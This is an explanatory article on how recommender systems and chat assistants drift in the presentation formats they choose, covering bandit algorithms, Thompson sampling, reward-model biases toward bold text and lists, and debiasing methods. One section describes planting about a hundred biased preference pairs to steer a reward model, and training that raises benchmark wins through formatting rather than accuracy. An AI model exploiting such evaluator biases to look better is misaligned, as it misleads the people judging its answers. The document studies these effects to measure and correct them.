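# Monitoring drift in the presentation formats that recommenders and AI assistants choose for themselves

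## What a presentation format is and why its choice matters

A recommender system is a program that picks a few items for a person from a large collection, such as films, hotels, news stories or goods in a shop. A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, answers requests in text, and many shops and search engines now run their own. These systems decide what to show and, increasingly, how to show it. The same facts about three laptops can appear as a list, as a table with a column for each machine, or as one large picture with two small ones below it. Designers used to choose the format by hand, and everyone saw the same one. A system that learns its formats chooses one for each request, using a rule trained on how earlier users responded. That rule can change from one month to the next without anyone at the company deciding to change it. Monitoring format drift means noticing such changes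 and tracing their causes.

### The basic terms

A *presentation format* is how a system shows a given piece of content. It includes the layout, the order, the emphasis (a badge, bold type, a coloured box), the comparison set (the rivals shown beside an item), the scale used for numbers, the defaults, and the controls for sorting or filtering. The *context* is what the system knows about the user, device, request and available content when it chooses a format. A *format policy* is the learned rule that gives each format a probability in a given context. The *objective* is the quantity the system is trained to increase, such as clicks, purchases or approval ratings.

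*Format drift* is any change over time in the formats a system chooses, whatever its cause, so it is not necessarily a fault. For example, a policy might show a comparison table to 60% of desktop users and 20% of phone users. With equal numbers of each, 40% of all users see the table. If desktop users grow to three quarters of the total, the figure rises to 50% even though the policy has not changed. *Policy change* is the part of the drift that remains when an analyst holds the contexts fixed, which is zero here.

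Format and content are easy to tell apart when the difference is a typeface or the order of a list, but harder when it is the comparison set, meaning the items shown together. Putting a cheaper rival next to a laptop changes how the laptop looks to a buyer, who also learns that the rival exists. The number of rivals matters too. In the experiments of *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017), adding a third option to a pair changed the effect of showing the pair together. For monitoring, it makes sense to count the comparison set as format, since the system chooses it along with the layout, but a change in it may also be a change in content.

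### How a format can reverse a choice

None of this would need much watching if people reached the same decision however a screen laid out their options. They often do not. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors in a used book store, looking for a music dictionary and planning to spend between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Each student received one of three questionnaires at random. The first described both dictionaries, and the other two described one each, as if it were the only one in the shop. Every version asked how much the student would pay, and the average answers were these:

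| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Each dictionary alone | $24 | $20 |
| Both side by side | $19 | $27 |

The order of preference flipped even though the descriptions of the books were identical in every condition. When students saw the dictionaries side by side, the fuller one's lead was far too large to put down to chance (p < .001). When each student saw only one book, the tidy one led, but a gap of that size would turn up about one time in ten if students valued the two equally. The test of the reversal itself, which compares the two gaps, was also decisive (p < .001). So the experiment firmly establishes that the side-by-side view moved valuations toward the fuller dictionary, but is less firm on whether people value the tidy one more when they see each book alone.

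A second experiment in the same article addresses that gap. Students set salaries for job candidates. The candidates were two programmers, one with better grades and the other with far more experience in an obscure programming language. Among students who saw only one candidate, those who saw the one with better grades offered about $5,900 more a year, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Students who saw both offered the experienced one $2,000 more.

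Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge in isolation. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, so a student who sees one book goes by the cover. A student who sees both books can also tell that one has twice as many entries. If this explanation is right, giving people another way to judge the hard attribute should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this with two CD players. One had cleaner sound, with a distortion figure of .003% against .01%, and the other held 20 discs instead of five. Students who saw only one player would pay $256 for the 20-disc player and $212 for the cleaner one, while students who saw both would pay $204 and $228. The reversal disappeared when other students also read that distortion in most players ranges from .002% to .012%. They would pay more for the cleaner player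 whether they saw one player ($222 to $177) or both ($222 to $186).

How much work a scale can do is clearer still in an experiment from Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*. They asked 294 students to rate a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10. The applicant had sat an unfamiliar exam, and each student saw one of four scores: 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400. Students who knew nothing else about the exam gave average ratings between 5.13 and 5.84, and no two scores produced reliably different ratings. Students who knew that the worst score was 1,100 and the best 1,400 gave averages of 3.04, 3.98, 6.52 and 8.30. A third group knew only that the average score was 1,250. Their ratings jumped at that point, from 4.71 for a score of 1,200 to 6.40 for 1,300, and hardly moved on either side of it. A shop that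 prints a bare "battery score: 1,300" beside a laptop, and then starts printing the range as well, could expect buyers to care much more about batteries. (The range is a fact in its own right, so this is another place where format shades into content.)

Order affects even readers who might be expected to look further. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, sends more than 23,000 subscribers a weekly email listing its new working papers, about 20 at a time. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) covers a period when papers were listed in the order staff finished processing them, which had almost nothing to do with their quality. Compared with other papers in the same week, the one at the top drew 33% more views, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. The last paper also gained some views and downloads, which fits the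 researchers' suggestion that busy subscribers skim and that the ends of a list stand out. The bureau has since randomised the order in each individual announcement.

Order seems to work differently from comparison and scale. A high position makes people more likely to consider an item, while a rival next to it or a printed range changes how much the item seems to be worth. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) used data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown hotels in random order to some of its visitors. Position changed which hotels people looked at, but it had no effect on which of those hotels they bought.

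The evidence for joint and separate viewing comes mostly from students answering questionnaires about imaginary purchases, so it may not generalize to other settings, but it has held up in one good test. Hsee (1998) had found a stronger version of the effect, in which people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more than 31 intact pieces plus a few broken ones. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated three studies from that article with 403 people. According to a later talk on the replication, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), people who saw the options separately valued the lesser one more in all three studies, with effects of .99, .32 and .76 standard deviations. There was weaker support for the less surprising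 finding that people who see both options prefer the larger one.

Presentation may influence real clicks more than it influences the prices people name in these questionnaires. Lee, Mazar and Morewedge (2026) argue in *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* that naming a price makes people think of market prices outside the experiment, so context changes their answers less. People who only pick an option don't have that reference point, and picks are mostly what recommenders record.

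### How a system finds such effects without looking for them

Hsee ended the 1996 article by advising manufacturers to arrange a direct comparison with a rival if their product is better on something hard to judge alone, and to avoid one if it is better only on something obvious. A marketing department needs the theory, or at least a hunch, to follow this advice, but a learning system can make the same choices without either.

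Consider a shop whose assistant answers requests for laptops. A customer asks for something suitable for university under $900, and four machines fit. The assistant has two formats. The *list* gives the four names in order of price, each with its memory, weight and battery life, all in the same type. The *comparison* puts the same four machines and the same facts into a table, draws a box around one of them and labels it "top pick". Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the assistant shows each format to 1,000 customers, and that 40 buy a laptop after seeing the list and 50 after the comparison. If the objective is purchases, training will raise the probability of the comparison. (How recommenders learn which layout to show is a subject of its own; any method that rewards purchases will push this way as long as the gap lasts.)

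The training process received only a code for the format, a description of the context, and a one or a zero for each customer. It did not need the idea that a box around one laptop discourages people from examining the other three, so nobody at the shop had to enter it. A large language model that composes the page might well have some internal representation of persuasion, since its training text includes a lot of sales advice, but the drift toward the comparison would happen without one. A company's system can therefore steer customers even when a search of the company's documents finds no intention to do so.

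The objective counts the ten extra sales the same, however they came about. The table may have let customers see that a machine costing $40 more had twice the memory, just as the side-by-side view gave meaning to the dictionary's 20,000 entries. Or the box may have drawn hurried people to a laptop that was wrong for them.

There is decent evidence that the helpful kind of discovery is common, at least for order. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022, last revised March 2026) also used the Expedia data, in which about 30% of search sessions showed hotels in random order. Moving a hotel up the list increased its bookings more if it was cheap or the sort of hotel people already tended to want. Greminger then fitted a model of how people scroll and click, and used it to simulate three rankings, designed to maximise bookings, the site's revenue and the benefit to consumers respectively.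 Each ranking improved all three outcomes compared with both random order and Expedia's own ranking, because placing expensive hotels above good ones loses too many sales to raise revenue. An earlier study of about a million sessions on the travel site Travelocity, *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue*, also found, with support from randomised experiments, that ranking by benefit to consumers can raise revenue. These results deserve only moderate weight, because other models fitted to the same Expedia data produced larger conflicts between revenue and consumer benefit, as Greminger acknowledges, and the simulations leave out income from sponsored places in the list.

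A format that shows more information does not necessarily reveal what people really want. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, points out that the reversal experiments leave open whether either way of viewing options is reliable. Side-by-side tables exaggerate differences that a person will hardly notice once the purchase is at home. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, found that people who compared outcomes directly overestimated how much happier the better one would make them. A later replication had mixed results overall, but its first study reproduced the original pattern, in which people overestimated the effect of differences of amount (selling 160 books rather than 80) but not of differences of kind. A laptop table mostly shows differences of amount, so it might lead people to buy a lot of memory they never use. The direction of a shift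 in format does not settle whether it harms users, so that needs a separate test.

Asking customers how satisfied they are is a weaker remedy than it seems. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) explains that a rating depends on the wording of the question, the rater's mood and the reference points in view, so it is a poor measure of any single underlying preference. A comparison table supplies reference points, so if the shop switched its objective from purchases to approval ratings, the format could influence the ratings directly, whether or not it helped the customer choose a laptop.

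### Three questions for the laptop shop

Suppose the assistant answers 30% of laptop requests with the comparison in January and 70% in June. The first question is whether the mix of formats has really changed, since the rise could also be normal variation or the result of a change in how the shop counts comparisons. If the mix has changed, the second question is what the assistant now favours. It may be tables in general, highlighted picks, or highlighted picks that happen to be expensive, and each would call for a different response. The third question is what caused the change. Training on purchases could have produced the whole rise, but so could back-to-school shoppers using desktop computers, a new line of laptops with more specifications to tabulate, or an unannounced redesign of the table in April.

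## How recommenders learn which layout to show

For each customer, the system picks a format from a menu, records what the customer does, and uses the record to adjust later picks. This short loop is enough to raise the laptop assistant's share of comparisons from 30% to 70%.

### One turn of the loop

Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026), in *Designing for the Next Click*, describe a recent version at Target, an American retailer, on product pages for visitors who arrive from outside the site. The designers first fixed a menu of 18 carousels, which are rows of products under headings such as "Users also Viewed". Each page had room for seven. When a visitor opened a page, the software assembled the context: 24 numbers covering the product's category, price and brand type, whether it was new, trending or on sale, and whether the visitor had recently viewed or bought it or something similar.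 The policy scored every eligible carousel in that context and showed the top seven in order. A carousel earned a reward of one if the visitor clicked on it and zero otherwise. Every day the company retrained the model on a window of recent logs. (Each carousel holds different products, so this menu mixes format with content, much as a comparison set does.)

The logs record how a visitor responded to seven carousels, but not how the same visitor would have responded to the other eleven. A system that shows only the current leaders collects no evidence about the rest. This is the *multi-armed bandit* problem. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts, as Google (2013) explained when describing how its Analytics service tested versions of a web page. The gambler wants to find the best machine, but coins spent testing the others can't be played on the one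 that looks best so far. Scott, also of Google, calls this trade-off "earn vs learn". In a *contextual bandit*, the payouts depend on the situation, so the system has to estimate how well each format does in each kind of context.

Target's bandit, LinUCB, predicts each carousel's click rate as a weighted sum of the context numbers, then adds a bonus that is larger when the model has seen few similar cases. A carousel with a mediocre record can therefore still reach the page if the model has little data on it. Target tested this for almost two weeks on 30% of its traffic, half of which kept a fixed order. After a few days of trying different orders, the bandit was putting "Users also Viewed" and "Discover More Options" in the top slot more often, and "Best Selling New Arrivals" less often. Click-through on the website was 4.9% higher than with the fixed order.

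### Thompson sampling in the laptop shop

Another common method, *Thompson sampling*, is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose that 10,000 customers have seen the plain list and 300 of them bought a laptop (3.0%), while another 10,000 have seen the highlighted comparison and 330 bought one (3.3%). The gap could be luck, because each format has a range of plausible rates, roughly 3.0% give or take 0.17 points for the list and 3.3% give or take 0.18 points for the comparison.

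For each new customer, Thompson sampling draws one rate at random from each format's range, with likelier rates drawn more often, and shows the format with the higher draw. The customer's response is then added to that format's count, which narrows its range slightly. (With *S* purchases and *F* non-purchases, the range is usually a beta distribution with parameters *S* + 1 and *F* + 1.) In this example, the comparison has the higher draw about 89% of the time, which is also the probability that it is better if the shop began with no opinion about the two formats. The method shows each format about as often as it is likely to be the best one, so it is also called randomised probability matching.

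If the observed rates stay at 3.0% and 3.3% as customers accumulate, the probability rises as follows:

| Customers who saw the list | Customers who saw the comparison | Probability that the comparison is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.89 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.997 |
| 20,000 | 90,000 | 0.987 |

The last row is closer to what would happen in practice, because a bandit that has begun to favour the comparison shows the list to few customers and so learns about it slowly. The end point is much the same. Nobody decides to retire the list, but the comparison goes from half of all laptop requests to nearly all of them because it produces three more sales per thousand customers. Over the same period, the shop's overall conversion rate rises from 3.15% to about 3.30%, which a manager could easily miss on a sales chart.

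The gap between two formats' average rewards strongly affects how quickly a recommender learns which is better. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (Halder, Pan and Khamaru, 2025) shows that if two options' rewards each have a variance of 1 and their averages differ by Δ, then in the long run, about 2 ln *T* / Δ² customers out of *T* see the worse option. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of customers who see the worse format. Increasing the total from one million customers to ten million raises that number by only about a sixth.

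However, dominance is weaker evidence of a lift than it looks. Halder and colleagues also simulated 10,000 runs of 10,000 choices between two identical options, and the first option's share of choices was about equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, prove this for options that always succeed. Each success makes the option that produced it look better, so an early lead makes that option more likely to be chosen again. If both options always fail, each showing makes the option shown look worse, and the split approaches half and half. Their simulations suggest that lopsided splits become common quickly as success rates rise from zero, so a system that rewards clicks is probably more prone to them than one that rewards purchases. Upper confidence bound methods, the family that includes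 LinUCB, behave differently. Kalvit and Zeevi prove that the basic version slowly approaches an even split between two equally good options. An analyst who finds that 90% of the layouts shown are comparisons needs to know which method chose them before treating the figure as evidence that comparisons sell more.

### From one banner to a whole page

Even a few choices about the parts of a page can produce many possible layouts. *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization* (Hill, Nassif and colleagues, 2017) describes an early attempt to deal with this at Amazon, using a message that promoted one of the company's services. The message had three possible images and two versions each of the title, the bullet points, the button and the link for declining, which makes 48 layouts. For 12 days the team split traffic equally between three Thompson samplers and measured how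 often each one showed the layout it chose most. A sampler that treated the 48 layouts as unrelated hardly settled on one at all, while a sampler that learned about each part separately settled in three days. The team's own method, which also allowed for pairs of parts that work especially well together, took nine days and settled on the same layout. That layout produced 21% more purchases than the median one and 44% more than the worst. The team estimated that an ordinary experiment with 48 groups would have needed 66 days to detect a difference of 5%.

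All three cases had the same menu, objective and pool of customers, so the speed of the drift depended on how much the model assumed the layouts had in common. Two shops with the same customers and objective could therefore drift at very different rates.

*Optimizing Whole-Page Presentation for Web Search* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2017) describes a more general method, in which "presentation" covers position, image size, typeface, colour and anything else that designers allow to vary. The search engine first shows results in random arrangements on a small share of traffic. It does this because the existing rules tie each kind of result to one arrangement, so a model trained on ordinary traffic could not separate the effect of a result from the effect of its placement. A model then learns to predict clicks and skips from content and presentation together. For each new search, the system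 looks for the presentation with the highest predicted score.

The researchers first tried this on simulated users whose attention followed rules the system was not given. From 100,000 random pages, it learned to put the most valuable items where those users tended to look, which was the top of a list in one case and the top-left corner of a grid in another. In a further test, one item was eye-catching and also drew attention to its neighbours. The model gave its highest score to the page with that item in the centre, where it could draw attention to more neighbours. However, the simulation assumed that looking at an item was good for the user, which may not be true of the boxed "top pick" in the laptop shop.

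The team tested the method on real data from a commercial search engine, covering hundreds of millions of page views in 2013, but could evaluate it only on random pages that matched its choice. The score was the number of clicked results minus the number skipped. When the score included everything above the third ordinary web result, the best version got 8.24 points per thousand pages, compared with 2.22 for a ranking method that used the same kind of model but ignored the layout.

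A page is also only one step in a visit. Qin and Liu (2022), in *Automate Page Layout Optimization*, used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the total reward to expect over the rest of the session if the system shows a given layout now. Such a policy can accept fewer clicks on this page in return for a purchase or a membership sign-up three pages later. The two Amazon researchers trained and tested it only on old logs, keeping the requests on which the network and the logged system agreed:

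| Logged layouts came from | Device | Average logged reward | Average reward where the network agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained ranker | Desktop | 1.76 | 3.41 |
| Random choice | Desktop | 2.24 | 3.25 |
| A trained ranker | Mobile | 1.38 | 1.79 |
| Random choice | Mobile | 2.34 | 2.43 |

The first row shows a gain of more than 90%, although the article's abstract puts the largest improvement at 36.69%. The random rows deserve more trust because, in the others, a network may agree with the trained ranker more often for customers who spend more anyway. We can learn little about whole sessions even from the random rows, since the test skips every step on which the choices differ. The method shows how a company could train for longer-term rewards, but these results are weak evidence that it would work on live customers.

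### What sets the direction and the speed

The choice of reward has the most influence on the direction in which a recommender's layouts change. In *Customer Long Term Propensity Driven Prime Video Page Composition*, Kini, Divvela and colleagues (2023) report that an earlier version of the recommender for the home page of Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, chose carousels under constraints on monetary value and variety. Paid transactions and subscriptions went up, but overall engagement fell significantly, mainly because customers streamed fewer TV shows. In a field experiment on display advertising, Schwartz, Bradlow and Fader calculated that a firm would gain about 10% fewer customers if its bandit maximised clicks instead of conversions. Target's bandit learned from clicks, and on the company's app click-through rose 2.4% while order conversion rose only 0.23%.

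Small details of the reward can change where a system places a whole category of results. Wang and colleagues subtracted a point for each skipped result. People often skipped shopping results at the top of the page, so the system learned to put shopping results there very rarely. A reward that counted only clicks would not have penalized those skips.

A nightly update can only use what has already happened, so delayed outcomes can distort what the recommender learns. In the laptop shop, a purchase takes minutes and a return takes weeks. If the update counts the sale and nobody later subtracts the return, a format that rushes people into buying the wrong laptop keeps full credit for the sale. A plain list may lose credit for sales to people who take time to think and buy after the cut-off.

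One way around this is to predict the slow outcome from a signal available the same day. *Design and Evaluation of Whole-Page Experience Optimization for E-commerce Search* (Lahiri, Jumde and colleagues, 2026) describes a contextual bandit with Thompson sampling that does this for the templates of Amazon's search pages, which determine how ordinary results and themed rows such as "Trending Now" are arranged. Separate models predict revenue, satisfaction and, on desktop only, whether the customer will stay on the page rather than abandon it. For each template, the system draws a value from each model and adds the values using fixed weights. It then shows the template with the highest total. The models update daily.

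The researchers defined satisfaction by its effect on spending over the 12 weeks after a search. They compared customers who made the same search on the same day from the same delivery area but saw pages of different quality, and adjusted for each customer's history and for short-term purchases. This works only if the differences in page quality were unrelated to unmeasured differences between the customers. The researchers say this is exactly true when experiments caused the differences in quality, and approximately true when events such as supply problems caused them.

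They applied the method to one aspect of quality, whether a search for a brand returns products of that brand. Each item counted in proportion to the pixels it filled, and each region of the page had its own weight. Weights derived from click rates were 0.60 for the first eight positions, 0.25 for the next eight and 0.15 for the rest. The 12-week estimates gave 0.63, 0.37 and zero. In a month-long worldwide test, the two versions changed the results as follows, compared with a control that had no satisfaction measure:

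| | Weights from clicks | Weights from 12-week spending |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +0.04% | +0.05% |
| Long-term revenue | −0.001% | +0.005% |
| Search click-through rate | +0.02% | +0.02% |

Lahiri and colleagues report that all of these differences, along with a 1.86% improvement in brand relevance, were statistically significant. Both versions also had new information about page content, so the satisfaction measure may not account for all of the gains over the control. The two versions differed only in the regional weights, which changed the sign of the long-term effect. The effects are tiny, and "satisfaction" here means expected spending.

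Exploration affects how fast and how far formats drift. Some commercial testing tools guarantee every variant a minimum share of traffic. Sitecore's *Understanding multi-armed bandit calculations* describes Thompson sampling that reserves at least 1% of traffic for each variant, so with two formats the comparison could never exceed 99%. Optimizely's *Maximize lift with multi-armed bandit optimizations* describes a cruder rule for numeric measures, in which the tool spreads a small fraction of visitors evenly over all the variants and shows everyone else the current leader. If that fraction were 10%, the comparison would jump to 95% of traffic as soon as it edged ahead. If the true conversion rates were 3.0% for the list and 3.3% for the comparison, there would still be about one chance in nine that the list was ahead after 10,000 customers each and got the 95% instead.

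When a recommender learns from a window of recent data, as Target's does, old evidence drops out and some uncertainty returns, so the mix of formats can keep changing even when customers' behavior doesn't. Wang and colleagues argue that search users want a predictable service, so their live policy always presents the same content in the same way. With a policy like that, drift comes in jumps when the company installs a new model.

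With personalisation, layouts can drift differently for different customers. When Prime Video began using each customer's predicted interest in TV shows, people with little interest saw few TV carousels among their top five and heavy viewers saw many. Under the old policy, everyone except the heavy viewers had seen about the same number. Time spent on the service rose 4.6% in the test. At Target, a search for an Apple Watch tended to bring up a "Best-selling Apple" carousel, and a product on sale brought up "Save on similar items". An average over all customers can hide such changes. If the laptop assistant starts showing students more comparisons and office buyers more lists, the overall share of comparisons might not change at all.

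A recommender can choose only from the formats its designers allow. Wang and colleagues report that business and design rules, such as fixing sponsored results at the top, usually leave only tens of possible presentations for a search. If a shop's designers don't include the option of a box around one laptop, its recommender will never show one, however long it trains on purchases. But adding a format also causes drift, because a bandit has to show the new format to learn anything about it.

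Limits of this kind become harder to write when a system assembles the page itself. *Learning Generative Ranking Policies for Whole-Page Optimization* (Qiu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at Meta that builds a page one item at a time. A separate evaluator, trained on logged pages, scores each finished page. To train the model, the researchers take a partly built page, try several candidates in the next position, have the model complete the page after each one, and raise the probability of the candidates that led to higher scores. They prove that exact updates of this kind never lower the expected score, and that repeating them leads to the page the evaluator rates best. Actual training only approximates these updates, and the model so far chooses and orders items but doesn't style them. Still, the proof suggests that such a system will drift toward whatever the evaluator scores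 highest, even where those scores are wrong.

*PageLLM* (2025) applies the idea to a large language model that generates the list. It uses one reward for individual items and another for the whole list, which comes from a model trained on comparisons between lists. Chat assistants learn from approval in much the same way, but they can use any format they can write.

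## How chat assistants learn to format their answers

A chat assistant usually writes its formatting as part of the text, a few characters at a time, rather than choosing from a set of layouts. In Markdown, a notation that many assistants use, two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold, and a hyphen at the start of a line makes a list item. The assistant's format policy is the set of probabilities it gives to such characters in each context, so any training that changes those probabilities can change how it formats its answers.

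### From a judgement to a format

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how the company updates ChatGPT. The company starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on good answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many requests, reward signals score the answers, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

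To create one common reward signal, people or another language model compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A *reward model* learns from many such picks to score any answer, so nobody has to judge every answer during training. When the judges are people, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

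*P*(A over B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

The probability that one answer is picked over another depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first answer leads by 1 and 88% when it leads by 2. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded picks as well as possible.

Suppose judges choose the answer with bold text 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. To fit those choices, the reward model has to add a bonus of about 0.41, which is ln(0.6/0.4), to the quality score of an answer that uses bold. A plain answer that would beat its rival 59% of the time if neither used bold therefore scores lower than the rival if only the rival uses it.

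Training can turn this mild preference into a strong habit. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard objective as the average score minus a penalty, weighted by η, for moving away from the starting model. The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(score/η) and rescales the results to add up to one. A constant bonus *b* for bold therefore multiplies the odds of bold by exp(*b*/η). If the laptop shop's assistant starts with bold in 10% of its answers, and its bold and plain answers are equally good, a bonus of 0.41 raises the share to 14% when η is 1. When η is 0.1, a value Zhang and colleagues used in some of their training, the share rises to 86%. Real training usually stops short of this optimum but shifts the share in the same direction.

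### Which formats the evaluators favour

To find out how large such biases are in practice, Zhang and colleagues collected answers from seven openly available models, kept those with a particular format, and made a copy of each with the format removed. This gave 200 pairs for each format. An evaluator with no bias should favour the formatted version about half the time. The table shows how often each one did, in per cent, with ties counted as half:

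| Evaluator | Bold | Lists | Links | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 87.25 | 86.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 75 | 97.25 |
| Pairwise-model | 97 | 93.5 | 84.75 | 70.5 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 64.5 | 15 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 62 | 28 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 27 | 55 |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5 | – | 58 | 26.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo is a general chat model that the researchers used as a judge, and the others are open models that can score or compare answers. The paper gives two figures for Zephyr-Beta on lists, 50% and 82%, and its detailed counts for GPT-4 Turbo on lists imply 71%. With 200 pairs, chance can move a result about seven points either way, so ArmoRM shows no clear bias on lists or emojis.

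Six of the seven evaluators favoured bold, but the six other than ArmoRM split evenly on emojis. Two companies could therefore start with the same assistant, train it with different reward models and see emojis spread in one product and disappear from the other.

A high win rate shows that a bias is consistent, not that it is large. If a reward model added a tiny constant bonus for bold and otherwise scored the two versions identically, bold would win 100% of these pairs. The table therefore can't show how much quality an evaluator would trade for bold text. Zhang and colleagues give two examples of such a trade, in which GPT-4 ranked one answer below another until the researchers added formatting to it. In one example, both answers correctly gave the length of a building's shadow as about 148.5 metres, so the reversal would have done a user little harm. Two examples also can't show how common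 the serious cases are.

Correcting one bias can also make another worse. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that another team retrained to remove several biases, but not format bias. Compared with FsfairX, its win rate for bold fell, but its win rate for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

The paper's human evidence comes not from this test but from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. The winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160, and winners were also more likely to contain bold text and lists. But the answers also differed in content, so the votes don't establish that formatting caused the wins. GPT-4's picks generally showed the same preferences more strongly, and they also favored links and emojis, which people's votes did not. The paper's abstract lists people among the evaluators with strong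 format biases, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

### How a small bias enters and grows

Zhang and colleagues next tested how much biased data it takes to change a reward model. They started with comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset scored by GPT-4, and deleted every example that contained the format under study. Then they added a few pairs in which the answers were identical except for the format, and labelled the formatted one as better. These are the resulting win rates on the earlier test:

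| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The smallest addition was at most about 100 pairs. So few can matter because only the format can explain the label on an added pair, whereas an ordinary pair of answers differs in many ways, any of which might explain the judge's pick. The researchers had also deleted every case in which a formatted answer lost, so the data contained no counterexamples. Ordinary data would contain some, so producing the same shift would probably take more biased pairs.

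The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n* selection, in which the assistant writes several answers and the system shows the highest-scoring one. It can only choose among answers that the assistant already writes. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a reward model trained on added pairs of both kinds. As the number of candidates grew, the share of answers with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

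Further training changes what it writes. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), as the researchers used it, the assistant wrote five answers to each request, the reward model picked out the best and the worst, and an update made the best more likely relative to the worst. The *offline* version did this once for about 60,000 requests. The *iterative* version split them into three rounds of 20,000, and the updated assistant wrote new answers for each round. The team also tried PPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores new answers throughout training. All three started from a model that hardly ever used bold:

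| | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37% | 26.96% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.42% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.06% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.76% |

After its first 20,000 requests, the iterative version was about as biased as the offline version was after all 60,000. Each later round began with an assistant that used more bold text than before, so the reward model had more answers with bold text to pick from.

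The AlpacaEval win rates in the last column would look like success to a product team. In this benchmark, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The win rates are corrected for length but not for bold text, which GPT-4 also favours. Scores on tests with right and wrong answers changed much less. Under iterative DPO, the score rose from 76.9% to 80.5% on school mathematics problems and fell from 63.4% to 62.8% on a programming test.

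The added pairs can't be blamed for the whole increase. Zhang and colleagues also measured a model that another team had trained by iterative DPO from the same starting point, using a reward model with more preference data and none of the planted pairs. That model used bold in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.74%. Ordinary preference data can evidently move an assistant at least as far toward bold text as deliberately biased data can.

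### Separating format from quality in a reward model

Zhang and colleagues tried removing the bias by deleting every comparison that contained a list or bold text. This discarded 57% of their pairs and made the reward model less accurate on all four parts of RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons with known preferred answers. They had more success with a reward model that produces two scores, one for quality and one for format. It is trained so that the sum of the scores predicts the judges' picks, with a penalty for any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. Win rates fell from 89% to 50.5% for bold and from 92.5% to 53% for lists, while accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same or improved. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also reports win rates near 50% with a different method.

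These methods remove only the biases that somebody has thought to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. The order of answer options needs a separate correction. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), every reward model tested was more accurate when the right answer was in certain positions, and most favoured the first position over the last. The correction reduced this bias in many cases but did not fully remove it.

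*BiasReducer* (2026) provides a harder test of whether a reward model has learned style in place of quality. It collects Chatbot Arena votes in which the person chose an answer over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown formatting. A reward model that relies on length and formatting will get these cases wrong.

### Style control on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

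Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, also uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but it gives a score to each model instead of each answer. A model can therefore climb the leaderboard by formatting its answers in ways that voters like. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group then running the site, published a version of the rankings that adjusts for formatting (LMSYS, 2024).

The method, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe, adds four features of each answer to the regression: its length, and its numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. If β is a model's strength, *z* is the difference between two answers on a feature and γ is the effect of that feature on votes, then

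log-odds that the left answer wins = β(left) − β(right) + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄

This is the same constant bonus, but the regression now estimates it explicitly and keeps it out of the model's score. For length, *z* is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so 520 tokens (fragments of words) against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33.

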